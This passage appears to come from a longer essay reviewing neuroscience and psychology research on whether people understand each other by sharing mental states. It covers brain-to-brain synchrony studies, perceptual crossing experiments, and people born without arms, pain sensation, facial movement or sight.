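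Outside inputs are a problem here too, since two people listening to the same story may show similar activity because of the story. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA*, a successor to DSA, addresses this by separating a system's own dynamics from the effects of outside inputs. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) fits one matrix for how the present state leads to the next and another for how inputs enter, then computes a separate distance for each. The method requires measuring the inputs, which is easier for an artificial network playing a game than for a person in daily life.

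None of these distances measures resonance by itself. Two identical clocks in different houses have the same dynamics without any contact, and the oscillators that locked 56 degrees apart would turn at different speeds if you separated them. To show that contact had made two minds alike, researchers would have to compare their dynamics before and after the contact, and preferably interrupt it to see whether the likeness lasted.

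## Brain experiments on people who talk or act together

If people understand each other by sharing mental states, talking should make their brain activity more similar, and the people whose activity matches best should understand each other best. Neuroscientists have tested both predictions by recording brain activity during conversations and shared tasks.

### How talk might align two people

In 2004 the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed an account of dialogue called interactive alignment. They argued that people who talk successfully come to use the same words and grammar, and eventually the same situation model, a mental picture of who is doing what, where and why. Much of this happens through priming, in which hearing a word or construction makes you more likely to use it yourself. If Ben calls the restaurant "the Italian place", you will probably call it that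 too, even if you normally use its name. The same happens with grammar. Someone who has just heard about a chef "giving a jug to a swimmer" becomes more likely to describe the next picture as a nurse "giving a hat to a sailor" rather than "giving a sailor a hat".

Pickering and Garrod thought that alignment spreads between levels, so sharing words helps people share a picture of the situation. But alignment can fail, as when you and Anna's sister talk about "the dinner" for several minutes while you mean the birthday dinner and she means the meal after the funeral. In their model, as *Interactional convergence in conversational storytelling* describes it, speakers who fail to align can try to repair the problem, and if that doesn't work, they begin to discuss the misunderstanding openly.

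This is a fairly precise version of the human-method claim, that people understand one another through resonance. Hearing Ben talk brings your picture of the situation into line with his, and you don't usually need a separate model of what he believes. But priming doesn't explain as well how you notice a mismatch. To realise that Anna's sister can't mean the birthday, you need some idea of what she would say if she did.

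### A storyteller and eleven listeners

Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010), in *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication*, used fMRI to look for alignment between a speaker's brain activity and her listeners'. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. A woman in a scanner told an unrehearsed 15-minute story about her first year at high school, as if to a friend. Eleven people listened to the recording while in a scanner. They then wrote down everything they could remember, and six raters scored how much of the story each listener had understood.

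The researchers tried to predict a listener's activity at each spot in the brain from the speaker's activity at the same spot, shifted by up to six seconds either way:

listener(*t*) = β₁ speaker(*t* − 6) + … + β₅ speaker(*t*) + … + β₉ speaker(*t* + 6)

The nine weights, β₁ to β₉, show whether the speaker's or the listener's activity comes first. For example, a large weight on speaker(*t* − 3) means that the listener's activity follows the speaker's by three seconds.

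The speaker's brain activity predicted the listeners' in areas that handle sound and language, and in others that people use when they think about what someone believes or wants. In most of these areas the listeners lagged by one to three seconds. The speaker could also hear her own voice, but if her activity had resembled the listeners' only for that reason, there would have been no lag, just as there was none between one listener and another. Stephens and colleagues call this speaker–listener coupling. The listeners heard a recording and could not influence the speaker, so the experiment is more like generalised synchronisation with a driving system than like a conversation.

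Two controls tested whether the match depended on communication. In one, a Russian speaker told a story to eleven people who knew no Russian. In the other, the researchers compared the first speaker's activity while she told a second story with the listeners' activity while they heard her first. Neither comparison produced a significant match. So hearing speech isn't enough, and the speaker and listener have to be dealing with the same story. But the match might be a result of understanding rather than its cause, because listeners who had worked out the words by some other means would still have been following the same events as the speaker.

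Listeners whose brain activity matched the speaker's across a larger area tended to remember more, with a correlation of 0.55, though this fell just short of the usual standard for significance (*P* < 0.07). The correlation was stronger, at 0.75, when counting only the areas where the listener's activity came before the speaker's. Eleven people are too few to measure either correlation precisely. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.9 for the stronger one.

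A simple version of resonance has trouble explaining the early responses, because listeners can't catch a state from a speaker who hasn't reached it yet. The listeners must have been predicting, and those who understood best also predicted the most. A simulation theorist could say that they predicted by running their own speech systems ahead of the speaker's, while a defender of models could say that they had learned how such stories go.

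Researchers later repeated part of the experiment with fNIRS, which shines near-infrared light through the skull to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. In *Measuring speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy*, listeners' brain activity again followed the speaker's with a delay, and the match disappeared when the speech was in a foreign language.

### The same input and the same movements

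Recording two people's brains at the same time (hyperscanning) allows real conversation but makes the results harder to interpret. Two people can show similar brain activity without any exchange between them, because both are seeing the same thing or making the same movement. Bolotta and Dumas (2022), in *Social Neuro AI*, cite an early experiment in which brain rhythms synchronised between people who were spontaneously imitating each other's hand movements. Moving a hand changes the brain's rhythms, so two people who moved their hands alike might show similar changes even if they couldn't see each other.

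Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, showed that the problem is serious for EEG, which records electrical rhythms through the scalp. He tested the most widely used measures of synchrony on simulated signals, where he controlled how strongly one affected the other, and every measure found connections that weren't there. Pseudo-pairs of people he had recorded separately also appeared to be connected, because the same task had given everyone's EEG a similar rhythm. A stricter significance test doesn't help, since the similarity is real. Burgess recommended the circular correlation coefficient, which measures whether two rhythms depart from their averages together and was less prone to finding false connections.

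Researchers also have so many ways to measure synchrony between brains that a team can probably find it with at least one of them. Hakim (2023) reviewed the field and counted 27 methods of computing synchrony. In *Interbrain synchrony: on wavy ground* (2022), the neuroscientist Clay Holroyd argued that the field had no accepted definition of it and no theory to guide the choice of measure in a given experiment.

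Antonia Hamilton offered a theory in *Hyperscanning: Beyond the Hype* (2021), which she calls mutual prediction. Suppose that part of your brain activity controls what you do and another part predicts what Ben will do, and that the same is true of him:

your activity = control of your actions + prediction of Ben's actions

Ben's activity = control of his actions + prediction of your actions

If controlling an action and predicting it produce similar activity, your first term will resemble Ben's second, and your second will resemble his first. Your brain activity will then be correlated with his, more strongly the better you predict each other. Kingsbury and colleagues found something like this in 2019 when they recorded neurons in pairs of mice. The animals' neural activity was correlated during social contact, and the correlation came from two groups of neurons, one responding to the mouse's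 own behaviour and the other to its partner's.

On this theory, two people who have good models of each other would show synchrony even if neither shared the other's state. A correlation between whole brain areas therefore can't settle the dispute between resonance and modelling, however well the experimenter controls for shared input.

### Experiments that hold the input constant

The easiest control is to swap the partners. If synchrony comes only from the task, it should be just as strong between two people who did the same task with different partners. In *Separable processes for live “in-person” and live “zoom-like” faces*, partners showed more similar brain activity face to face than over a live video link, and the difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pairs. But shuffling controls only for what all pairs have in common. If one person laughs and her partner laughs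 back, they share a sound and a movement that no shuffled pair shares.

Other experimenters remove possible causes of synchrony one at a time. Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam magazine, describes a 2018 experiment by Fishburn and colleagues in which people completed a puzzle together. For comparison, people also did the puzzle alone, watched others do it, or watched a film together. Any extra synchrony during the joint puzzle would be hard to attribute to hand movements or the sight of the pieces alone.

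Kuhlen, Allefeld and Haynes (2012), in *Content-specific coordination of listeners' to speakers' EEG during communication*, found a neater solution. They filmed twelve people telling short stories, then superimposed the videos two at a time, with both voices playing. Twelve listeners watched these and attended to one speaker or the other. Everyone watching a given video received the same light and sound, yet listeners who followed the same speaker had more similar EEG than listeners who followed different ones. Listeners' EEG also correlated with that of the speaker they were following, most strongly when it lagged by about 12.5 seconds, which is too long for a reaction to single words. Kuhlen and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the situation model, which a listener needs several sentences to build.

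### Brain similarity after a discussion

If contact makes two minds alike, some of the likeness might outlast the contact. Sievers, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus-building conversation leads to neural alignment*, tested this with 49 business students:

1. Each student watched five ambiguous film clips in an fMRI scanner and answered questions about what was going on.
2. Nine groups of about four met to discuss the clips and agree on an interpretation. Nine other students skipped this step.
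3. The students watched the clips again in the scanner, along with new clips from later in the same films.

Nearly all the students in the discussion groups said they agreed with their group's conclusion, and different groups reached different conclusions. On the second viewing, brain activity had become more alike within each group, while in the control group similarity mostly fell. During the new clips, which nobody had discussed, people's brain activity was again more like that of their own group than that of other people, particularly in the upper part of the frontal lobes.

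This design avoids the main objection because everyone saw the same films in the scanner, where nobody could react to a partner. The conversation must have changed how the students watched, perhaps partly by changing where they looked. Many of the brain areas where activity became more alike are involved in vision and motion. Sievers and colleagues suggest that conversation aligns people's future attention, as when a group that has decided the quiet brother is the thief all watch his hands.

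Pairs whose beliefs became more similar, as measured by their answers to the questions, also became more similar in brain activity. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.09, so each measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. The researchers note that their results apply only to these films and groups.

Students whom the others saw as high-status spoke more and signalled disbelief in others' proposals, and their groups ended up less aligned. Students at the centre of the school's friendship network encouraged others to speak, and their brain activity was more likely to move towards that of the rest of the group. Perhaps they are well connected because they let other people change their minds.

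In *Having a chat and then watching a movie*, pairs watched a film together, talked face to face about something else, then watched a new film. Their brain activity near the right temporoparietal junction, an area behind the ear that people use when thinking about others' beliefs, was more similar after the conversation than before it. This similarity increased more for real partners than for pseudo-pairs, whose members had each talked to someone else. The researchers suggest that talking gave partners some general common ground. But because partners watched the films together, they may also have paid more attention to each other's reactions after getting acquainted.

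None of this measures how well the students or partners understood one another. Sievers and colleagues asked people what they thought was happening in the films, but didn't ask them to predict what another member of the group would say about a new one. Agreement and understanding don't always occur together, since you can follow every step of an argument that you reject. Yet in *Interpersonal Agreement and Disagreement During Face-to-Face Dialogue*, pairs showed more synchrony when they agreed than when they disagreed, although they talked and listened in both cases.

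### Pairs who invent signals

Priming works best when two people already share a language. In *Cerebral coherence between communicators marks the emergence of meaning*, Stolk, Noordzij and colleagues (2014) had pairs play a game in which they could not use language. One player knows where both players' tokens should end up on a small grid and can tell the other only by moving a token. To show which way a triangle should point, for example, the player might move a square out and back in that direction. The partner has to work out that this movement is a message and what it means.

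The experiment distinguished between two explanations of how people understand such signals. If each movement primes an association in the partner, the two brains should be synchronised around the time of the movements. If the players build a shared idea of what the signals are for, their brains should be synchronised over longer periods, as the idea changes. The results favoured the second explanation, because activity in the players' right temporal lobes was synchronised on a timescale independent of the signals, and only in pairs with a history of playing together.

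Shared input and shared movement explain the synchrony poorly, because it didn't track the signals. But two players who formed the same theory of the signals at the same time might also show it. Stolk and colleagues also report that the synchrony was absent when players used stereotyped signals, whose meaning they had already settled. The players presumably still understood these signals, so this kind of synchrony accompanies reaching an understanding but isn't needed to keep it.

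### Conversations recorded from inside the skull

A correlation between two people's brain activity doesn't show what the activity has in common. Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, tried to isolate the part of the correlation due to the words. They recorded five pairs of epilepsy patients talking freely, face to face, using electrodes on the surface of the brain that are fast enough to follow single words.

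The researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, to turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list depends on the words before it, so "cold" gets a different list in a sentence about the weather than in one about an unfriendly colleague. For each electrode, they fitted a rule that predicted brain activity from the embeddings, at every moment from four seconds before a word to four seconds after it. They tested the rule on parts of the conversation they had not used to fit it. Then they used a rule fitted to the speaker to predict the listener's activity.

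The rules predicted the speaker's brain activity best about 250 milliseconds before a word began, and the listener's about 250 milliseconds after. A rule fitted to one brain also predicted the other, with the speaker's activity coming first. Embeddings that took account of context gave better predictions than one fixed list of numbers per word, and better than information about grammar or speech sounds. *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, an earlier version from 2023, reported that embeddings from an untrained GPT-2 did much worse and that random numbers predicted almost nothing.

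Zada and colleagues also used the older method of correlating activity in the two brains directly. The correlation was strong, but it wasn't tied to the moment anyone said a particular word. Gestures, facial expressions and neighbouring words all contributed to it, which makes direct correlations hard to interpret.

The speaker's brain activity before a word can't be a reaction to its sound, and the same rule linked words to activity in both brains. This is good evidence that speaking and listening use a common code for what a word means in context. It is weaker evidence about understanding another mind, because the experimenters didn't test whether the listeners had understood. Even if they had, you could share this code with Anna when she says she is fine and still not know whether she is. How similar brains and language models are is a separate question.

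### Stimulating two brains at once

If matching brain activity helps people understand each other, then making two people's brain activity match should improve their understanding. Researchers have tried this by passing weak alternating currents through the scalp, which can influence the brain's rhythms. They give both people the same current and vary only the relative timing. Either the two currents rise and fall together (in phase), or one rises as the other falls (antiphase). Each person receives the same stimulation in both conditions, so any difference in the results must come from the relative timing.

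Novembre, Knoblich and colleagues (2017), in *Interpersonal synchrony enhanced through 20 Hz phase-coupled dual brain stimulation*, applied electrical currents over the motor areas of pairs of people tapping a finger in time with each other. The partners tapped more closely together when the currents were in phase at 20 cycles per second than when they were in opposite phase or when the stimulation was fake. The benefit was clearest in the first few taps. Currents at 2 or 10 cycles per second had no such effect.

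This shows that timing between brains can affect timing between hands, but a common clock would have the same effect even if neither person knew anything about the other. At 20 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 50 milliseconds. If people tend to start a tap at a certain point in the cycle, currents in antiphase will push their taps 25 milliseconds apart, and currents in phase will bring them together.

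In *Dual brain stimulation enhances interpersonal learning through spontaneous movement synchrony*, Pan, Novembre and colleagues (2021) used a task closer to communication. An instructor taught a learner a song while both received electrical currents over the inferior frontal area, which is important for speech and music. Learners sang better after in-phase stimulation at six cycles per second than after antiphase stimulation or stimulation at a faster rhythm. The pairs also began to move together, which seemed to account for part of the improvement. Pan and colleagues concluded that synchrony between brains is enough to improve the transfer of information.

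That conclusion goes a little too far. The currents can make it hard to record brain activity during stimulation, so it is difficult to confirm that the brains synchronised. The currents also pass through the skin, and in 2019 Asamoah, Khatoun and Mc Laughlin showed that stimulating nerves in the skin can produce some of the effects that researchers had attributed to direct stimulation of the brain. Two people who feel the same faint rhythm on their heads are again receiving the same input. Learning a song from someone is also a good test of copying what she does, but it gives little evidence of whether you know what she thinks.

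### Understanding without much synchrony

Several findings suggest that people can understand each other with little measurable synchrony. *Two-Person Neuroscience and Naturalistic Social Communication* describes an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which pairs talked face to face or back to back, either in dialogue or with one person doing all the talking. Only face-to-face dialogue increased synchrony, and the increase was in the inferior frontal cortex. Yet people can hold a conversation back to back, as they can on the telephone. But Bolotta and Dumas cite a study that found synchrony between people who took turns speaking and couldn't see each other. The two studies used different recording methods and measures, so it is hard to say whether they conflict.

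More engagement doesn't reliably bring more synchrony either. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* (2024) notes that researchers had expected it to, and that the growing number of experiments has no straightforward interpretation. It asks whether a loss of synchrony might itself be a sign of personal involvement. That is possible, but if both more and less synchrony count as evidence of a good conversation, you can't use synchrony to identify which conversations were good.

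Recent reviews are more careful about what each method can detect. Berni (2026) notes that EEG is fast enough to follow turn-taking but picks up blinks and facial movements, while fNIRS tolerates movement but is slower and reaches only the surface of the brain. People often smile and nod in conversation, so EEG is most vulnerable to interference in the situations that interest researchers in this field. Hamilton, Southgate and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythms of interaction*, review coordination in brain activity, behaviour and bodily responses, and emphasise its timescale. This emphasis makes sense because a shared smile lasts a second or two, while a shared idea of what a film is about can last for days. *Investigating EEG Interbrain Synchrony Methods* finds that synchrony between brains still has no formal definition backed by a suitable theory, despite warnings from Burgess and Holroyd.

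There is also little evidence on whether people need similar brains to understand each other. Bolotta and Dumas describe a simulation in which two model brains synchronised more easily when their wiring and rhythms were similar, as Bach's remark about architecture would suggest. But conversations between autistic and non-autistic people are a better test of understanding.

### The view that understanding happens between people

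Some philosophers think all these experiments look for understanding in the wrong place. In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that people make sense of things together, through an interaction that can sustain itself. They give the example of two people who meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both step to the other. Each is trying to end the interaction, but their attempts keep it going, so neither person's intentions alone can explain what is happening.

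On this view, two people can understand each other without being in similar states, as when one complains and the other consoles. *Mirroring and beyond* makes a related argument in neuroscience, that mirroring is one form of a more general relation in which each person's activity depends on the other's. For example, a calm mother and her crying baby can be closely coupled.

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher has defended a similar position, called interaction theory. He rejects both theory-theory and simulation as accounts of how people understand each other in everyday life. He argues that when a colleague scowls at you, you see that she is angry without first noticing the shape of her mouth and then inferring or simulating a feeling behind it. In his view, the scowl is part of her anger. He explains more complicated cases by the stories that teach people from childhood why others act as they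 do.

The brain may infer anger from a face even when seeing it feels immediate, just as you read this page without noticing how you recognise the letters. Interaction theory has more trouble explaining how we understand people who are absent. When you wonder whether Anna will come to dinner, you aren't interacting with her, so your answer must depend on something you retained from earlier meetings. Gallagher can say that you know her story, but a defender of behavioural models would call that knowledge a model.

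In 2010 De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher made the claim more exact. An interaction can make understanding possible, as good lighting does, but they hold that it is sometimes part of the understanding itself. Correlations between brains can't easily test this, because they measure how similar the brains' activity is, and the claim doesn't require any similarity.

Gorman and Yao (2026), in *Shifting Relational Paradigms for Affective Computing*, tried to measure interaction without relying on similarity between people. They analysed recordings of four-person meetings and tested whether changes in the expressiveness of one voice helped predict changes in another's within the next second. When two people were talking at once, the share of tests showing such a link was about seven percentage points above chance. They found far fewer links when people spoke separately. They call the study preliminary.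 In a shared room, microphones can also pick up other people's voices, which might produce some links of this kind when people talk over each other.

### Finding a partner by touch

The experiment that De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher rely on most is perceptual crossing, which Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published in 2009 as *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. Two blindfolded people sit apart, each with a computer mouse that moves a cursor along an invisible line whose ends join to form a loop. Whenever a person's cursor touches something, a small device presses on their finger. The press is the same whatever the cursor touches.

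Each player can meet three things on the line:

- the other player's cursor, which feels the contact too;
- a "shadow" that follows the other player's cursor at a fixed distance, moving exactly as it does but feeling nothing;
- an object that never moves.

The players have to click when they think they have met the other person. The shadow makes this hard, because it moves just as a person does.

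| | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other player | 52% | 66% | 1.3 |
| Shadow | 15% | 23% | 1.5 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.3 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct. But the last column shows that, for each contact, players were no more likely to click on the other person than on the shadow, so they couldn't tell the two apart by touch. They could recognise the fixed object because it didn't move. Most of their clicks were correct because they met the other person more than three times as often as the shadow.

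This happened because people who feel a press turn back to find what caused it. If you touch your partner's cursor, she feels a press too and also turns back, so you keep crossing each other. But if you touch her shadow, she feels nothing and carries on, taking the shadow with her. Contact with a person therefore lasts longer than contact with a shadow, and its length depends on both players.

The result supports the idea that an interaction can accomplish part of a task that looks like a problem for one mind. It is less clear that the result counts against shared states. When the two players keep crossing, they feel presses at the same moments and make similar movements, so a defender of resonance could say that contact has made their states change in similar ways. But neither player uses this similarity to identify the other, and it could be a by-product of the search.

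The task doesn't require much of a mind either. In 2008 Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hiroyuki Iizuka evolved very simple simulated agents that found each other on such a line in a similar way. These agents had more trouble with the fixed object than with the shadow, because two agents hovering over each other produce much the same pattern of contacts as one agent hovering over a fixed object.

In 2014, Tom Froese, Iizuka and Takashi Ikegami asked human players how clearly they had been aware of the other person when they clicked. Players tended to report the clearest awareness when the two had been actively responding to each other, so the interaction may affect what people experience as well as where they click. Still, the players learned only that somebody was there. The experiment didn't test whether they knew what the other person believed or wanted, or what she would do next if the line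 changed.

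## People who understand states they have never had

The brain recordings show that people who understand each other often have similar brain activity, but not whether understanding requires it. A more direct test is to find people who can't enter a particular state and see how well they understand others who can. Some people are born without arms or sight, and others have never felt pain or moved their faces. If you have to share a state to understand it, these people should not understand others who reach, look, wince or smile.

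### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma found neurons in macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey picked up food and when it watched someone else do so. They called these mirror neurons and proposed that people understand actions through a similar mechanism. On their account, when you see Ben reach for a glass, your brain translates his movement into the motor commands you would use to make it. Because you know what you are doing when you make that movement, you know what he is doing. Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) quote Rizzolatti and his colleagues as saying that we understand an action when the sight of it makes our motor system "resonate". This would be resonance on a small scale, since seeing Ben's arm move starts a process in you that unfolds as his does.

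Rizzolatti's group allowed that people might recognise an action by sight alone, but thought that only this matching let them grasp its meaning immediately, without inference. Their evidence included patients with damage to the brain's motor areas who could no longer recognise familiar actions. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), Vannuscorps and Caramazza point out that such damage usually extends beyond the motor areas and often affects attention and vision too. They also describe a patient called J.R., whose motor areas degenerated on both sides of the brain. Over three years J.R. found it increasingly hard to perform actions, but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. But J.R. had learned these actions before falling ill, so people who have never performed them provide a better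 test.

### People born without arms

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, these participants could recognise, predict and remember arm actions as well as people with typical arms. A conference summary of the work, *Motor simulation does not underlie action perception* (2015), reports only five such participants, with controls of similar age and education.

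One result is especially hard to explain by simulation. People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it is, but only if an arm could comfortably reach that position. Researchers had taken this as a sign that viewers simulate the movement in their own motor systems. But people born without arms made the same error, so they had somehow learned what arms can do without having any.

The 2023 experiments added three people, for a total of eight, and compared them with 27 controls. In one test, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar, and participants saw longer and longer clips of each until they could name it. The people born without arms needed a median of 4.3 clips, if anything slightly fewer than the controls' 4.7.

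Another test used point-light displays, which show only 12 moving dots marking the actor's head and joints. None of the participants had seen such displays before. The table gives the median number of actions each group recognised. It leaves out a woman born without arms or legs, who did worse than the controls on both kinds of action.

| Group | Arm actions, out of 20 | Other actions, out of 20 |
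|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without arms | 10 | 18 |
| 27 controls | 14 | 17 |

Both groups recognised nearly all of the arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video, so the actions themselves weren't hard to recognise. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier concluded, from two people who did well with the dots, that people could recognise actions even in these displays without using the motor system, but they changed their minds after testing more participants.

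They suggest that the motor system helps when you can't recognise an action at once. Covertly copying a movement may help you remember it for longer, as repeating a telephone number does. Consistent with this, people born without arms find it harder to remember hand postures for even a few seconds. If copying only aids memory, it gives no special insight into the person moving. But it may also bring to mind an action you have performed yourself, which is closer to what Rizzolatti proposed. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

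The results fit the fragility claim that understanding without resonance works in familiar cases but fails in unfamiliar ones. A point-light display is a distribution shift, and people who could make the movements themselves recognised them better. But the people born without arms still recognised half the arm actions, and the sample included only eight such people. One had working hands just below her shoulders, so she may have been able to simulate some finger movements. Recognising violin playing from moving dots is also very different from knowing what the violinist is thinking.

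The linguist David Kemmerer takes a similar middle position in *Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons*. He agrees with Hickok that mirror neurons are not the basis of understanding actions, but thinks Hickok goes too far in denying the motor system any significant role.

### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, asked whether such people can tell how much pain others are in. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, describes twelve patients who showed no discomfort when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or exposed their skin to temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. The patients and a control group took three tests:

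- They rated how painful various situations would be for someone else, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings were no different from the controls'.
- They judged from people's faces whether they were in pain. Again the two groups were very similar.
- They watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, without seeing the person's face or hearing a cry. The patients gave lower ratings on average, varied more among themselves and found the clips less upsetting.

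You can do well on the questionnaire without having felt pain, because people often talk about dentists and mosquito bites. A grimace is also familiar, even to someone who has never grimaced in pain. In the clips, the patients had to work out how much a fall hurt from the fall itself, while the controls could probably remember their own falls. As with the point-light displays, a person who has never had the state does worse when the usual signs are missing.

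Not all the patients gave low ratings, however. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy tended to rate others' pain as more severe, but the control group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people can understand and care about others' pain without having felt any, but may greatly underestimate it unless they are empathic enough to make up for their lack of experience.

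The researchers compared the patients' ratings with the controls' ratings, not with what the gymnast felt. People who can feel pain might overestimate how much a fall hurts, and the mug owners who misjudged their own asking price show that having the right kind of mind doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Still, it would be surprising if the patients were more accurate than the controls.

Danziger later scanned the brains of people with this condition. According to the abstract reproduced in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), his team expected less activity in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex. Many researchers think these areas allow people to resonate automatically with others' pain. But a later review, *Walking a fine line*, reports that seeing others in pain activated both areas in patients and controls alike.

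This probably doesn't mean that the patients shared the pain after all. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that the patients also used additional areas at the front of the brain. They may have worked out what the other person was feeling, and this may then have activated the insula and cingulate indirectly. Or these areas may respond to anything important, not specifically to pain. A study by Tim Salomons and colleagues, described in Health Imaging, supports the second explanation. They applied painful stimuli to the hands of two people who can't feel pain, and saw normal activity in the brain areas that scientists call the "pain matrix". If those areas can be active in someone who isn't in pain, similar activity in two brains is poor evidence that two people share a pain.

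People who can feel pain may still use their own experience to understand others. In the hypnosis study, reducing people's sensitivity to their own pain also reduced their brains' response to other people's pain. Danziger's patients seem to have relied more on deliberately considering the other person's feelings. According to the British magazine The Psychologist, the more empathic patients showed more activity in brain areas that people use to take another's perspective, but the controls showed no such link.

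### People who can't move their faces

Theodor Lipps thought you recognise a feeling by imitating the gesture that expresses it. Some psychologists hold a modern version of this view, in which you faintly copy a smile and notice how you feel. People with Moebius syndrome can't do this, because their faces have been partly or completely paralysed since birth.

In 2010 Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto tested 37 adults with Moebius syndrome and 37 controls over the internet. The two groups were equally good at naming the emotions in photographs of faces, and people with more severe paralysis did no worse. The sample was large for such a rare condition, but the researchers didn't examine anyone in person. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* criticises the one large adult study in this field for assessing both performance and neurological problems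 indirectly.

Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports five tests given to 11 people with Moebius syndrome and 25 controls. Several of the 11 did worse than the controls, but others did just as well. The researchers call this an existence proof, because one person who recognises expressions normally without being able to copy them is enough to show that copying isn't necessary. They add that such people may have compensated by developing unusually good visual skills, so other people might still use copying.

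The people who did worse aren't clear evidence for copying either. Moebius syndrome also restricts eye movements, and *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* describes problems with faces that go beyond reading expressions. A person who has trouble perceiving faces will probably misread some smiles, whether or not she can smile herself.

Children may depend on copying expressions more than adults do. In *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation*, 13 nine-year-olds with the syndrome had weaker bodily responses to expressions than 16 other children, and were slightly worse at recognising emotions. The researchers take this as evidence that people use their own bodies to read expressions. Children with Moebius syndrome may instead take longer to learn this skill by other means. If so, the adults may have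 developed something like what Livingston and Happé call deep compensation in autism, in which a person reaches the same ability by a different route.

### Blind people and what others see

A person blind from birth can't watch other people's faces and has never had the experience of seeing. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* credits the neuroscientist Marina Bedny with pointing out that blindness removes both of these ways of learning about minds. In 2009 Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe, the critic of simulation, scanned blind and sighted adults while they listened to stories. In some stories a character formed a belief by seeing something, and in others by hearing it. According to *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, thinking about other people's minds activated the same brain areas in both groups. Bedny and her colleagues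 also found that the two groups' brains responded similarly to beliefs that came from seeing.

This doesn't prove that the blind listeners understood seeing as well as the sighted ones did, because the same brain areas could be active while someone gets the answer wrong. But a person can know a lot about sight without having it. A blind woman can know that Ben, at the window, will be able to see the van arrive, and that Anna, in the hall, won't. She can know that sight works at a distance but is blocked by walls and fails in the dark. Nagel thought this kind of structural knowledge could be explained to a person blind from birth. It helps her predict what Ben will do when the van arrives, though it doesn't tell her what the van's red paint looks like to him.

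She probably learned most of this from conversation. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested children aged seven to ten with false-belief tasks. In a typical task, a child has to say where someone will look for a toy that another person moved while she was out of the room. The 23 totally blind children did worse than the 60 sighted children, and the size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no deficit in a different group, many of them older, using verbal tasks. The researchers suggest that the children relied on language to make up for what they couldn't see, but they did not test this.

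Language probably helped in the other cases too. People who can't feel pain grow up among people who complain about it, and people without arms hear others name the actions they are watching. This makes the cases less like understanding an alien, who wouldn't have spent years explaining itself to you. But conversation can't make someone who is unable to feel pain feel a toothache, so these people must have gained knowledge about others from it rather than a copy of their experience.

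### The double empathy problem

Two people might also have trouble understanding each other because their minds work differently in general, even if neither lacks a state the other has. Bach said that people who are wired differently find it hard to resonate with others. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that non-autistic people are often just as bad at understanding autistic people as the reverse. He called this mutual difficulty the double empathy problem. Psychologists had mostly blamed such misunderstandings on a deficit in the autistic person.

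If the mismatch causes the trouble, two autistic people should communicate well with each other. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and her colleagues tested this by telling one person a story, which that person told to the next, and so on down a chain. The researchers counted how many details survived. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, a follow-up, reports that 72 adults took part, 24 each in autistic, non-autistic and mixed groups. The mixed chains lost details faster than the others, while the autistic chains did about as well as the non-autistic ones. People in mixed chains also felt less rapport with their partners.

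These results became well known as support for Milton, but they came from only nine chains of eight people, three of each kind. Each retelling depends on the one before, so if one person early in a chain has a poor memory, everyone after her has less to pass on. One or two such people could have made the mixed chains look worse.

*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports the team's next, larger test, with 311 people. A journal had accepted their plan before they knew the results, so they couldn't change their predictions afterwards. They also varied whether the story was true or made up, and whether people knew who in their chain was autistic. They expected mixed chains to lose information faster and have less rapport.

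This time, mixed chains passed on as much information as the others. The researchers suggest that differences in method and a more varied group of participants may explain why the earlier result didn't reappear. The larger test still gives no reason to think that autistic people are worse at passing on information, but it removes the best evidence from these studies that a mismatch makes this harder.

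Rapport differed between chains again, but not as the researchers had predicted. People in non-autistic chains reported more rapport than the others. If similarity alone produced rapport, autistic chains should have shared this advantage. Telling people about their chain's diagnoses increased rapport, perhaps because a listener who knows that her partner is autistic is less likely to mistake a lack of eye contact for boredom. If so, knowing the diagnosis improves her model of him without making their minds more similar.

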